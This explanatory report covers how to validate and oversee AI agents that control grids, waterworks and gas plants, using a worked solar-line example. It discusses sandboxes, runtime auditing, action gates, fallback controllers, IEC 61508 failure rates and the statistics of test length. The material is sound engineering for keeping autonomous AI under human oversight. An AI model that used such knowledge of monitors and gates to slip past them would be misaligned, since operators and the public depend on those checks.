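# Sandbox testing and runtime auditing of autonomous AI in critical infrastructure

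## What autonomous control of critical infrastructure means

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, gas plants and railways. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls their physical equipment, including pumps, valves, breakers and turbines. Much of it works in loops. For example, a sensor measures the level in a water tank, a controller compares the reading with the level the operator wants, and a valve opens or closes until the two match. Plants have used this kind of automation for decades, and some operators now let an artificial intelligence (AI) system choose the valve position, the chemical dose or the power limit. The AI system has autonomous control when its commands reach equipment without a person approving each one.

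For example, a power company might run a local line with solar units along it. On a bright afternoon, the units feed in more power than the nearby houses use, and the voltage on the line rises. To keep the voltage down, an AI agent reads the voltages and sets output limits, which cap how much power each unit feeds in. Limits that are too high can let the voltage damage customers' appliances, while limits that are too low waste cheap electricity.

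### The layers of a control system

Engineers commonly describe an industrial control system with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0, the equipment, to level 5, the company's business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI use by level. The last column adds the solar line.

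| Level | What sits there | Example of AI use | On the solar line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings from the devices train a predictive model | Voltage sensors, solar units |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model balances load or holds a known safe state | The controller in each unit that applies the output limit |
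| 2: local supervisory | Control-room systems and operator screens | A model spots early signs of an equipment fault and alerts the operator | The system that displays voltages and sends out limits |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Databases of past readings, production management | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance | The archive of voltages and limits |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Ordinary office and company IT | A language model or agent streamlines a business process | Planning and billing |

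A programmable logic controller is a rugged industrial computer that runs a control task. The control-room systems at level 2 include supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software that operators use to monitor and control equipment, often over a wide area.

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, in some cases on data exported from the OT network. This split makes sense because a bad output at level 1 can move equipment before anyone has read it, while a language model that misreads a maintenance report in the office wastes a few hours of someone's time. But the split is only common practice, and no technical barrier keeps language models out of the lower levels.

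A system's level also doesn't determine its power to act. A model at level 3 may print a recommendation, or it may write a new target value that a controller at level 1 carries out seconds later. CISA encourages designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system has no standing access back in. This works well for forecasting. The solar agent is a control system because it sends limits back down to the units, so it cannot work this way.

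### Fixed logic, learned controllers and language-model agents

Conventional automation follows rules that an engineer wrote. A typical rule closes the inlet valve when a tank is 90% full. Engineers often write these rules in ladder logic, a graphical programming language for industrial controllers.

A learned controller derives its rule from data. K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, uses one to dose chemicals. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how the system measures the temperature, pH, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity of the incoming water and sorts the water into one of ten types. It then predicts a dose with a regression model, injects it, and corrects the dose using later readings. Operators who set doses by hand relied on a laboratory test and a reference table, and took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in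 the water.

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a score for each result, and gradually favours the actions that score well. To avoid this trial and error on a live gas plant, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, built a simulator of a Saudi plant and trained its controllers there. Yokogawa calls them "AI agents", using "agent" in an older sense that does not imply a language model.

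A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to a written prompt. An agent built on an LLM runs the model in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into four steps. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or calling a software tool, and updates its memory with the outcome. Unlike a tank rule or a dosing model, such an agent can put together a sequence of actions that nobody specified in advance.

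Fixed logic is the easiest to verify, because an engineer can read each branch and test both sides of each threshold. The rule may still be bad, but they can find the line that contains the mistake.

A learned controller has many fitted numbers in place of such lines. If testers rounded each of K-water's four measurements to 100 steps, they would face 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations, before counting how the readings had moved over the past hour. A good dose at one combination does not guarantee a good dose at the next. Training data are also scarce for the situations where the stakes are highest. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns of erratic decisions in a natural disaster that the data barely cover, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes a similar point about cascading failures. Even a controller that tested well can suffer drift, a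 loss of accuracy as the plant or its data move away from what the model learned. A controller trained by reinforcement learning also depends on its simulator, because it has not been trained on anything the simulator leaves out.

LLM agents bring further difficulties. Developers usually build randomness into the model's output, so the same input can produce different actions, and one clean run proves little. Errors can also accumulate over a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects one, it finishes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so the figure is a rough guide, but testers still have to examine whole sequences as well as single answers. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. CISA's guidance concludes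 that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, where safety means protection from physical harm. On the solar line, this advice would rule out using an LLM as the device that disconnects the units when the voltage climbs too far. The company would still have to decide whether to give an LLM the authority to set ordinary output limits.

### Degrees of authority

The company could give the solar agent any of four degrees of authority:

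- Advice: the agent displays a suggested limit, and an engineer who agrees with it types it in.
- Action after approval: the agent prepares the command and sends it once the engineer has confirmed it.
- Action under supervision: the agent sends each limit at once, while somebody in the control room watches and can stop it.
- Unattended action: the agent sends limits with nobody watching, and only automatic protection and later checks stand behind it.

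Autonomous control begins with action under supervision, because from there on no person approves the individual command.

Requiring an operator's approval is a careful choice for rare decisions but suits frequent ones badly. K-water's system runs its analysis every one to five minutes, or between 288 and 1,440 times a day. An operator who had to confirm a new setting each time would soon be clicking without reading. Supervision protects the plant only if the person can notice a fault and act within the process safety time, the interval between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually and to leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. As staffing falls, a control room that starts with supervised action can end up with unattended action without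 anyone deciding on it.

How much authority an AI system should reasonably have depends on the task. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for "bounded autonomy" and match four modes of human oversight to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk and the severity of possible consequences. CISA's general guidance is more cautious and advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A single site can also give AI different degrees of authority for different tasks. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes an AI system that switches equipment such as pumps on and off by itself. When forecast power demand exceeds the target peak, however, the system only raises an alarm, and its maintenance software detects faults and suggests causes.

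### Sandboxes, auditing and review

A sandbox, in the technical sense, is an environment in which engineers can test an AI system while isolating it, monitoring it, stopping it when necessary and keeping the evidence. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For the solar line, U is the agent under test and E is a model of the line. B is the boundary, for instance a network with no route to the real units. C is the set of conditions that testers can vary, such as sunshine, demand and faults. M is the measuring instruments, I is the means of intervening in a run, and A is the preserved record, including software versions and settings. R is the residual risk, such as a sensor fault that nobody thought to try. A simulator supplies only E and becomes part of a sandbox when combined with the other parts. Testers use a sandbox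 to learn how the system behaves under conditions they choose, with any harm contained.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement for trials supervised by an authority, which decides whether a trial may go ahead and on what terms. It produces approvals, trial plans and reports, and it lets the regulator learn about a technology before writing rules for it. Singh and colleagues argue that this legal framework cannot by itself provide technical validation. People easily assume that a technology admitted to a regulatory sandbox has been tested, because technical test environments are also called sandboxes. If the solar company entered a regulatory sandbox, it would still have to build the test environment and run the tests.

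Runtime auditing means continuously recording and checking an AI system's inputs, decisions and effects while it operates, to detect whether it is outside its permitted bounds early enough to intervene. For example, each time the agent sets a new output limit, an auditing program could compare the resulting voltage with the voltage the agent predicted, and hand control back to a simpler method if the gap grew. Reviewing a complete log the next morning doesn't count as runtime auditing, because it is too late to stop a bad command.

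Post-hoc review examines the records after a run, a period or an incident has ended. It aims to establish what happened, why, and who was responsible, and it can take weeks, whereas runtime auditing may have only seconds. Reviewers need a trail that includes the tools the agent called, the version of its instructions and any human override, in logs that reveal tampering. An LLM agent can also give a fluent account of its own reasons, which reviewers need to check like any other claim. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish after-the-fact narratives, which merely rationalise an outcome, from explanations that supply testable evidence. Many companies lack the necessary records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

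### How far AI already acts on equipment

Water treatment offers the clearest examples of AI that acts. Shin reports autonomous control of all eight treatment processes at South Korea's K-water, from the intake valves to chlorine and ozone dosing, in a programme that covers 43 plants. In May 2025, the city of Daejeon put automatic dosing of coagulant, a chemical that clumps dirt together so that it settles, into full operation at one plant (The Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). In April 2026, Busan launched a project that includes autonomous plant operation (Busan Metropolitan City, *Mayor Park Heong-joon*, 2026).

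In the gas industry, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controllers directly run acid gas removal at the Fadhili plant of Aramco, the Saudi energy company. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in place. The company reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas), and says that a detailed evaluation is still under way. K-water and Yokogawa both want to sell or export the technology they describe. Their reports show that learned controllers are running real equipment, but provide much less evidence of how safely they run it. Both companies give figures for savings and efficiency, but neither reports how many faults occurred or how often an operator had to take back control.

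Power companies have mostly used AI to give advice rather than to control equipment. Wilden describes AI that forecasts demand and ranks maintenance jobs, and says wider use is held back because nobody can audit the outputs. POWER, a trade magazine, cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives in which 42% were still at an exploratory or early stage. But RAND reports that grid operators have started to use AI to isolate faults as well as to monitor lines, and that some commercial buildings let it adjust heating and cooling automatically. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports regulators' warning that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

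Survey figures probably overstate how much utilities use AI agents in practice. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports an April 2026 Deloitte survey in which 38% of 60 investor-owned US utilities were piloting or deploying agentic AI. That figure merges pilots with deployments and does not separate office work from control. The most mature uses of AI in the survey were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. Work on agents for the grid itself is at the research stage. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks among the projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US national laboratory that is testing AI to support human grid operators in its own control centre. The laboratory combines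 language models with knowledge of physics because language models hallucinate.

K-water may be the first to combine the two kinds of system. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026) announces a project to integrate generative AI, which includes language models, into the autonomous system that already runs the company's treatment plants. K-water will then have to decide which settings, if any, the new component may change.

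## Setting the operating limits and the pass mark

An operator should decide what counts as a pass before testing, because a team that has already seen the results can usually find a standard that the system met. For the solar line, the power company has to write down what it wants to claim about the agent, what could go wrong, what the agent may do, how the line returns to a safe state, and how many unsafe actions it will tolerate. The limit on unsafe actions determines the size of the test, which is often larger than people expect.

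### The solar line in numbers

Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions a day, each of which sets output limits for the solar units on one distribution line. The agent must keep the voltage along the line between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value. An unsafe action is a set of limits that would take the voltage outside this band. In early simulations, the agent proposes an unsafe action in 1 of 1,000 decisions, or about once every five days. The company will allow an unsafe action to reach the grid in at most 1 of 10,000 decisions, or about once every 50 days.

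The agent alone misses this target by a factor of ten. The company can use it only behind an action gate, a separate check that approves or rejects each proposed action before it reaches equipment. The gate has to stop at least nine out of ten unsafe proposals, and the pass mark applies to the agent and the gate together.

| What the company writes down | Meaning | Entry for the solar line |
|---|---|---|
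| Deployment claim | The statement about behaviour in service that the tests should support | Agent and gate let at most 1 unsafe action in 10,000 decisions reach the grid |
| Hazards | Conditions that can lead to harm | Voltage above 1.05 or below 0.95 of nominal |
| Operating envelope | The conditions and actions within which the AI system may act | All voltage sensors working, line in its normal layout, no tools except the one that sets limits |
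| Safe state | A condition in which no hazard develops and to which control can return | Every unit at or below 40% of its rated power |
| Process safety time | The time left to intervene after a fault | 60 seconds |
| Fallback controller | A simpler, verified controller or manual procedure that takes over when the AI system stops | A fixed program in each unit that applies the 40% limit |
| Tolerated rate | How often an unsafe action may reach equipment | 1 in 10,000 decisions |

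According to Singh and colleagues, a test shows that a system had some property in a particular sandbox, over the scenarios the testers ran. It supports the deployment claim only as far as six kinds of assumption hold. On the solar line, the company would assume that its model reproduces the real voltages (fidelity), that the scenarios include the difficult afternoons (coverage), that the sensors would reveal an overvoltage (observability), that a failed test could do only limited harm (containment), that results from the model carry over to the street (transfer), and that somebody with the authority to refuse will review the evidence (governance). Once the company has written these down, a critic can challenge a particular one. For example, if a house halfway along the line has no sensor nearby, the observability assumption is in doubt.

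Every safeguard must finish within the process safety time. If the sensors report every 10 seconds, a check takes 5, the communication link takes 5 and a solar unit needs 20 to reduce its output, recovery uses 40 of the 60 seconds. The agent's 200 decisions, spread over 12 hours of daylight, are more than three and a half minutes apart, so its next one would come too late. An engineer in the control room would probably also be too slow.

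In the safe state, the company only loses some solar energy. Other plants have no safe state that is so easy to reach. A waterworks that stops dosing chlorine stops protecting its customers from germs. This difference affects the whole design. IEC (2000), part 7 of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, shows how for plants that run several versions of a program side by side. If there is a safe state, the designers can require all versions to agree and send the plant to the safe state whenever the versions disagree. Without one, the designers need a way to pick an answer, such as a majority vote.

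### How hazard analysis supplies the entries

Engineers find most of these entries through hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines each quantity in the design with guide words that describe a deviation. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists guide words including "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late", and teams also use "no", "more" and "less". For each combination, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow and what would stop it.

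Applied to the solar unit's output limit, "more" means the limit is too high, which creates the overvoltage hazard. "Late" means a limit that was right under cloud arrives after the sun has come out, and the team has to work out how long the line can tolerate the resulting overvoltage, which is the process safety time. "No" means the command is lost, so each unit needs a fallback program that works without the network. "Other than" means a limit meant for one unit reaches another. If the agent is built on a language model, the team should also use "other than" to ask which other software tools the agent could call, and the envelope should exclude those it doesn't need.

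System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the control loop instead. It considers four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is hazardous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. This is useful for AI because a controller can give an unsafe command even when no component has failed. Suppose engineers temporarily feed part of the line from a neighbouring substation. The agent reads every sensor correctly but still chooses commands for the normal layout. STPA would help the team find this case, and they could then restrict the agent to the normal layout.

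How often the company can tolerate an unsafe action depends on how much harm the action does and what other protection is in place. Neither method determines that frequency.

### How many clean decisions make a pass

Suppose that unsafe actions reach the grid at an unknown rate p, and that decisions are independent of each other, like tosses of a coin. Each decision is then safe with probability 1 − p, and n decisions in a row are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants a test long enough that a system right at the limit of tolerance would come through without a failure only 5% of the time:

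(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 1/10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 decisions. At 200 decisions a day, the company needs 150 days of live data. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6 and the test lengthens to about 230 days. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same two multipliers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, but don't endorse either confidence level for every case.

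The 95% describes the test rather than the agent, and means that a system at or beyond the limit would pass at most one such test in 20.

A zero-failure test can also reject a good system. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, the agent and gate would have about a one in four chance of failing the test. The company can reduce this risk by allowing a failure or two in a longer test. With one permitted failure, it finds the number of decisions n by solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives about 47,400.

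| Failures allowed | Decisions needed | Days at 200 a day | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 150 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 237 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 315 | 97% |

The company has to choose its row before the test starts. If it plans for zero failures, sees one on day 140 and then extends the test to 237 days, a system at the limit has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

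Fixing a fault produces a different system, so the count of failure-free operation should restart at zero. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a bad fix can make software worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The count should also restart when engineers retrain a learned controller or change a language-model agent's instructions or underlying model.

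### Why decisions in the same weather count for less

Decisions on the solar line are not independent. If the agent handles fast-moving cloud badly, it may make many mistakes on one gusty afternoon and none during three weeks of clear sky. A clean record from those three weeks contains 4,200 decisions but provides very little evidence of how the agent handles cloud.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of clustering. If m decisions fall on each day and any two decisions on the same day have a correlation of ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 200, a correlation of only 0.01 triples the test to about 450 days, and a correlation of 0.1 lengthens it to more than eight and a half years. The company can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because it would need failures to see whether they cluster. It can at least count the distinct spells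 of weather in its data and report that number next to the number of decisions.

The start date also matters, because a 150-day test in Europe that starts on 1 October ends in February, before the bright, mild days when solar output is high and demand is low.

The company could count days instead of decisions. One unsafe action every 50 days would then correspond to a claim that at most 1 day in 50 contains any unsafe actions. If the days are independent, the company needs 149 clean days to support that claim at 95% confidence, however strongly the decisions within a day depend on each other. However, the claim doesn't limit how many unsafe actions a bad day might contain. Ladkin and Littlewood take a similar approach to software with memory. If a program carries information from one input to the next and resets at set times, they count the whole sequence of inputs between resets as a single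 input. Similarly, an agent that remembers the morning's decisions until a reset at midnight would complete one trial a day.

Ladkin and Littlewood list further conditions, all of which an AI system can easily break. The chance of failure has to stay constant, so the arithmetic does not cover a controller that keeps learning in service. Testers must detect every failure. The distribution of inputs in service must also be identical, not merely similar, to the distribution in the test. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. That combination never appears in the operating records but occasionally appears in a new user's data, and the software then fails at its main task despite its perfect record. They also describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS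 jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

A learned controller with frozen settings and no memory comes closest to meeting these conditions. A language-model agent with memory, random outputs and a supplier who updates the model is much further from meeting them, although the company can bring it closer by keeping to one model version and resetting the memory. In both cases, connecting ten new solar units to the line changes the inputs, so the old test no longer covers them.

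### The failure rates of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (least demanding) to SIL 4 (most demanding). It uses one scale for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously. The bands below follow the list published by PR electronics, a maker of signal-conditioning devices, and the amounts of evidence follow Ladkin and Littlewood. The evidence shows only that a function meets the most lenient limit of its band, at 95% confidence.

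| Level | Low demand: failures per demand | Clean demands needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
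| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The solar company's agent falls under the table's hourly scale, because it makes 73,000 decisions a year and the low-demand scale is for functions that act at most once a year. The company tolerates 1 unsafe action in 10,000 decisions, which would be the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 if the low-demand scale applied. On the hourly scale, that rate is one unsafe action in 1,200 hours, which is more than 80 times too frequent even for SIL 1. The company therefore can't treat the agent and its gate as a safety function. It can accept this rate only because a separate device in each unit disconnects the unit when the voltage climbs too far.

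The standard doesn't require anyone to run software for 34 years. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that software takes on the integrity level of the safety function it belongs to. The standard then recommends development methods suited to that level, but doesn't require a demonstration that the software achieves the failure rate. They think such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate failure rates that low.

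### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

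They also examine a popular shortcut, in which engineers repair each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the curve. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take around 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

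Littlewood and Strigini add an argument about prediction. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 150 trouble-free days, the solar company could therefore expect only a 50% chance of another 150. An observer would need to see a billion trouble-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more, unless they had strong reasons for confidence at the start.

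As an exception to this argument, Butler and Finelli show that testers can measure very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs much faster than real time. They set the exception aside because flight control takes at least ten inputs a second. The solar agent makes only about eight decisions an hour. If one simulated decision takes 10 seconds, a single computer can run 30,000 in three and a half days. A hundred computers could run the 2.5 million decisions in 300,000 hours of operation in about three days.

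Simulation lets the company test faster, but the company then has to trust the simulator. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits the pair's earlier paper and accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. It concludes that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the part of the test that judges whether each output was right. If the line model underestimates the voltage at the far end, 2.5 million decisions judged correct will all contain the same mistake.

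Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider this use of probability infeasible for design faults and a temptation to self-delusion. Others have defended approving systems without proof of extreme reliability on the grounds that such proof is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which methods make a system safe enough are already disagreeing about probabilities, and may as well do so openly. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. This seems right for the solar agent. The company can realistically run a test of 30,000 decisions and learn something from it, provided nobody presents it as evidence of SIL 1.

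### Prior evidence, simpler protection and narrower claims

When test data is scarce, the usual response is to add other evidence. According to a research report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), neither testing nor an audit of the development process can give adequate assurance of a digital safety system on its own.

Experience with earlier products provides extra evidence, but less than engineers tend to hope. If a company's last n systems all met their target, and nothing else is known about the next one's chances, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how closely software systems resemble each other. IEC therefore sets strict conditions for trusting a software component on its history, including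 an unchanged specification, at least a year of service, a known pattern of demands and no safety-related failures. A language model released last month would not qualify, but a dosing controller that has run unchanged for two years might, for the same job on similar water.

Simpler protective layers help much more. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, similarly recommend designs with few interacting parts, so that engineers can analyse how the system could fail.

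On the solar line, suppose the company accepts a damaging overvoltage at most once in 100,000 hours. Unsafe actions reach the grid once in 1,200 hours, and each one requires the disconnection device to act, so the device may fail in at most 1.2% of cases. To show this with 95% confidence, technicians need about 250 test-bench trials without a failure. Testing the whole arrangement in service would take 34 years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* divides the tolerable rate of harm by the rate of demands in the same way for functions that rarely have to act. The solar device would act about seven times a year, which is too often for the low-demand scale, so the 1.2% is a planning figure and not a safety integrity level.

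The same reasoning applies to the gate. If it stops all 29 unsafe proposals in a test, the company can be 95% confident that it stops at least nine in ten. But the 29 must resemble the unsafe proposals that the agent actually makes, because blocking crude examples that an engineer invented proves little.

These savings depend on the layers failing independently. If the agent and the disconnection device read the same faulty voltage sensor, both will miss the overvoltage. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two safeguards thought to be independent. Having separate teams develop the layers doesn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others.

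The company could also claim less by letting the agent act only in the range of sunshine and demand that the tests covered, and leaving everything else to the fallback program. In a study for the NRC, researchers similarly used a plant's existing risk assessment to define the conditions under which a reactor's digital safety system would have to act. They could then concentrate their tests on those conditions to estimate how often the system would fail.

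A claim can also cover a shorter period. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could enter service under less stringent requirements, as long as the people responsible openly present this as a decision about acceptable risk. By their formula, after 150 clean days the solar company has a 29% chance of a clean year and an 83% chance of a clean month. The company could reasonably limit its claim to one month, in a season it has tested, and renew it as the record grows.

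## Building the sandbox and testing in stages

Once the solar company has written down the pass mark, it needs somewhere to test the agent. It should begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and then connect the agent to more of the real system at each stage. That way, engineers find most faults before they can do any damage. They can also locate a new fault more easily, because only one part of the set-up has changed since the previous stage.

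### The eight parts of the solar sandbox

The eight parts that Singh and colleagues list make a practical checklist, because each gap limits what the company can learn.

| Part | Entry for the solar line | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Agent, action gate and fallback program, each at a fixed version | The results describe a system the company will never run |
| Environment | A model of the cables, transformer, solar units, sunshine and household demand | Nobody can see what an output limit does to the voltage |
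| Boundary | A separate network with its own passwords and no route to the real units | A test command can reach a customer's roof |
| Controllable inputs | Weather, demand, sensor faults, message delays, network records, operator instructions | Testers have to wait for difficult conditions |
| Monitors | Voltage at every house, every message with its time, every tool call | Testers miss an overvoltage between two sensors |
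| Interventions | Pausing the run, cutting the agent's connection, sending units to the 40% limit | Testers cannot stop a bad run |
| Evidence | Versions, settings, inputs, logs and the result of every run, including failures | Nobody can repeat the run or check the score |
| Residual risk | A list of what the tests leave out, such as two sensors failing together | Managers mistake untested cases for safe ones |

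The gate is part of the system under test because the deployment claim covers the agent and the gate together. The monitors should still record each proposal before it reaches the gate. In a simulated month of 6,000 decisions, the gate might block six unsafe proposals. If the log contains only the final limits, that month looks the same as one in which the agent proposed nothing unsafe.

Monitors also have to measure more than the agent can observe. In a simulation, testers know the true voltage at every house, including houses without a sensor. On real equipment, they depend on instruments that need calibration. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot gripper on a test stand, where a missing calibration file can make a complete record of contact forces useless as evidence of safe contact. Similarly, a voltage sensor that reads 0.01 too low would report 1.045 when the voltage is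 1.055, and the log would show no problem.

Companies often own some of these parts already and assume they have a sandbox. A cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defences, can record every packet of a false command, but without a model of the power line, nobody can tell whether the command would have raised the voltage.

### Five stages from archive to street

Each stage drops an assumption that the previous one relied on, and brings a danger that the company must control before it starts.

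| Stage | Assumption it drops | New danger | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | The supplier's performance figures hold for this line | Customer data leaks to the model's supplier | The agent reads the records correctly and calls no forbidden tool |
| Simulation | The agent's actions don't affect its later readings | Errors in the line model make bad limits look safe | The model matches measured voltages, and the agent and gate pass the planned number of decisions |
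| Software-in-the-loop | The installed software behaves like the test version | A test command reaches a real unit | Messages arrive intact, restarts are harmless, and an independent emergency stop is ready |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real devices respond as the model predicts | Electric shock, fire, damaged equipment | Every recovery finishes within 60 seconds |
| Supervised field trial | The model and the chosen scenarios match the street | Overvoltage in customers' homes | The record is clean without hidden help from operators |

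In an offline benchmark, the agent receives readings from the archive and proposes a limit for each moment. Engineers then run a power-flow calculation, which works out the voltages from the power entering and leaving the line, to see whether each limit would have been safe. For an LLM agent, they should also record the steps between receiving the readings and proposing the limit. *PowerBench* (2026) tested several leading language models on synthetic power-system data. The models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several devices together. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, and a better search tool won't help if the solar agent fails in this way.

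An archive cannot react to the agent. The reading at 13:04 reflects the limit that somebody set at 13:00, whatever the agent proposed.

In a simulation, the agent's limit changes the next voltage it reads, so the simulation can reveal faults that develop over time. Suppose the agent reads a voltage of 1.06 and cuts all units to 50%. It then reads 1.00 and restores them to 100%, which brings the voltage back to 1.06. Each step looks sensible on its own, but as the cycle repeats, the line spends half the afternoon above its voltage limit. A long simulation also helps test the gate. If the agent makes one unsafe proposal in every 1,000 decisions, a run of 30,000 decisions produces about 30 proposals that the gate should block, roughly the number the company needs to show that the gate stops nine in ten.

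These results depend on the line model. Singh and colleagues want separate evidence for each physical quantity that a claim depends on, so a simulator that shows a robot's grasp convincingly still needs a check of its contact forces. On the solar line, the quantity to check is the voltage at the worst-placed house, because the model can match the average voltage along the line well and still be wrong at that house. If the model differs from the measurements by up to 0.01, testers can allow for the error by failing any simulated decision that takes the voltage above 1.04 or below 0.96.

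*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a control system built around a simulation of this kind. A language model plans a series of actions, such as opening a switch or reducing demand, and another component carries them out on a copy of the network. A validator then checks whether the plan has cleared the violations without causing new ones. If not, it restores the copy and requests a new plan. The researchers tested six language models as planners on three standard test networks, with up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four models solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63% and 44%.

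All six ran inside the same surrounding software, so a test result applies to a particular combination of model and software. The experiment also shows how a simulation can make an agent look better than it would on a real network. The validator can undo a bad plan on a copy without harming anyone, but on a real line the customers would already have had the overvoltage. The planner is also allowed to place a battery wherever it would help, whereas a real network only has batteries where somebody has installed them.

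Software-in-the-loop testing keeps the simulated line but uses the software that the company will install, including the control-room system. Many faults at this stage are mundane. One program may send "40" to mean 40% of rated power, while another reads it as 40 kilowatts. A server may restart and send out yesterday's limits. The installed software also comes with real passwords and network addresses, so a test command can reach a real unit. Before the first run, somebody should try to reach one from the test network and confirm that the attempt fails.

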